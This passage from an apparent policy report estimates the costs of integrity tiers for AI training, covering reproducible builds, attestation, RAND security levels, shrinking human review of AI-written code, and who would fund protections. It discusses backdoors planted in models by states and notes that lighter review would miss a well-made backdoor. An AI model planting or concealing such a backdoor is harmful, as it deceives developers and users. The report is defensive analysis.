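The researchers then contacted the maintainers of 50 projects and interviewed 12 developers. Ten said that they neither prioritised reproducibility nor considered it during development. Many of the technical causes, such as a program recording when it was built, were ordinary and had known solutions. Others were harder to fix. Some developers had put secret material into the protected program, so no outsider could rebuild it, and some projects depended on several organisations, none of which controlled the whole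 build.

A laboratory that chose hardware attestation for Tier 4 would face the same problem. Its chips could correctly sign the digest of a secret training program, but outsiders couldn't connect that digest to any code they had read. The laboratory would have to show an auditor the source code and make the program reproducible, so attestation doesn't avoid the work of reproducible builds.

People who want reproducible builds also find them hard. Fourné and colleagues interviewed 24 contributors to the Reproducible Builds project. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on the subject, these contributors saw timestamps, folder names in build paths, and general randomness as their most pressing obstacles. Wilde and colleagues add that the interviews revealed limited awareness and poor documentation.

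Some practitioners doubt that the effort is worthwhile. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) describes an industry meeting where some participants thought that a company with reproducible builds could meet most of SLSA's requirements. Others valued provenance but saw little use in getting the same output twice. For AI training, this doubt is reasonable when an auditor repeats only a small sample, since a 1% audit has only a 1% chance of finding a single altered segment. It is less convincing for small jobs, which an auditor can repeat in full for a few hundred dollars.

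### Estimates for state-level security

RAND's security levels for model weights measure resistance to theft, so their costs don't translate directly to the tiers here, but they do suggest how quickly costs grow. RAND found that cost and effort "rise significantly" from one level to the next. Its fourth level requires SLSA Level 3 for all the software a developer uses, and sacrifices much more productivity and convenience than the levels below. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture, which is one reason the laboratory's budget gives a wide range for lost research time.

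Developers may already do much of the work the lower levels require, so these levels may add little cost. RAND says in a report on protecting algorithmic secrets that most frontier developers might already follow practices that match the measures at these levels. If the same is true of integrity measures, the person-year estimates for Tiers 1 and 2 may be too high.

At the highest level, time is as much of a problem as money. According to SecurityWeek, the measures in RAND's 2024 report could take five years to put in place. Under the SL5 draft, developers would start on buildings and chip orders years ahead, so that they could switch to the highest level within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues warn that their rules may prevent developers from training one model across several sites, because large transfers between the protected areas would have to travel on encrypted disks.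 A laboratory that relies on several data centres might then need a single much larger one.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale training and inference facilities at that level would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. This is more than a hundred times the laboratory's budget for Tier 4, but it would pay for buildings that can withstand attacks by a major state and serve many training runs.

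A smaller facility may be possible sooner. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could now build centres at that level with proven technology, provided the centres only run finished models. These centres would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted access, so researchers who change their training code every week couldn't work in them.

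### Whether AI agents will make the levels cheaper

Banerjee argues that AI agents will tolerate the inconvenience of security more easily than people. An agent waiting for approval can work on another task, and it won't resign over problems logging in to the cluster. This could remove much of the $12.5 million in lost research time. Thiergart and colleagues already design their rules for a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research.

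Agents could also do much of the set-up work. If they halved the small team's hours, its total cost for all four tiers would fall from $44,000 to about $24,000. But someone who understands the platform would still have to check their work, since a badly configured signing service can produce valid signatures on false records.

The cost of human approval may rise instead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 proposed code changes by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set out to double the number of code changes per engineer. By the end of the study period, the company attributed about 90% of its changes to AI.

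| Measure | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of proposed changes | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review, and mostly coped by approving more of them without comment. The company would have needed about twice as many reviewers to keep both the workload per reviewer and the share of changes reviewed by humans at their old levels. At the end of the study, nearly a third of the changes had no human reviewer, so the company would have failed a two-person rule like SLSA's Source Level 4.

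The company's software didn't obviously get worse. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. caution that these measures miss many defects. They would also miss a well-made backdoor, because developers don't undo a change that seems to work. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI and let its developers choose when to start using the tools, so a laboratory with stricter rules might see a smaller drop in human review.

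Agents therefore seem likely to make records cheaper and approvals more expensive. In the earlier example, 1,000 agent-written changes a day required about 21 full-time reviewers, who would cost the laboratory $10.5 million a year at the assumed salary. At 10,000 changes a day, review would cost about $105 million a year, well above the rest of the budget. Reviewing only production code would avoid most of this cost, but the laboratory would then depend on the barrier between experiments and production.

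### Who would pay

A developer has some reason to pay for integrity itself, since a public backdoor scandal would drive customers away. Nevo gives two reasons it would still spend too little. A backdoor planted by a foreign state for use in a war wouldn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, and most of the eventual damage would fall on other people. A developer that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that don't.

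Banerjee and Aarne likewise doubt that the market will pay for the necessary research and engineering. Nevo wants the US government to own the most secure data centres and run them with private partners, much as it does with its national laboratories. Public money makes sense for protection against foreign states, because few customers would pay for that separately. It is harder to justify for Tiers 1 and 2, which would cost a frontier laboratory about 2% of the cost of one training run and help it investigate its own break-ins.

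Small developers have the opposite problem, since most of their costs don't shrink with the size of the model.

| Cost as a share of the ordinary training bill | Small team | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 140% | 0.2% |
| Tiers 1 to 4 | 1,700% | 22% |

A government that required Tier 3 for every model could drive small teams out of the market while barely affecting the largest companies. Banerjee and Aarne would apply their requirements only to frontier systems, partly to spare smaller developers the cost of compliance. But a large customer could still demand a high tier in its contracts, and a small team that wanted the work would have to pay to comply.

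Volunteers who maintain open-source software may have no income to cover the costs, and many have no second reviewer. In the discussions that Tamanna and colleagues studied, some participants suggested that maintainers working alone could review each other's projects. This costs no money, but it takes more time from people who are already unpaid. However, open-source developers who have already published their data and code lose no secrets to an auditor.

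Shared services could lower the fixed costs most. If Hugging Face spent ten person-years building signatures and basic provenance into its upload process, it would pay about $5 million at the salary assumed for the laboratory. Spread over its 2 million models, that comes to $2.50 each, compared with the $3,700 that the small team would spend to reach Tier 1 on its own.
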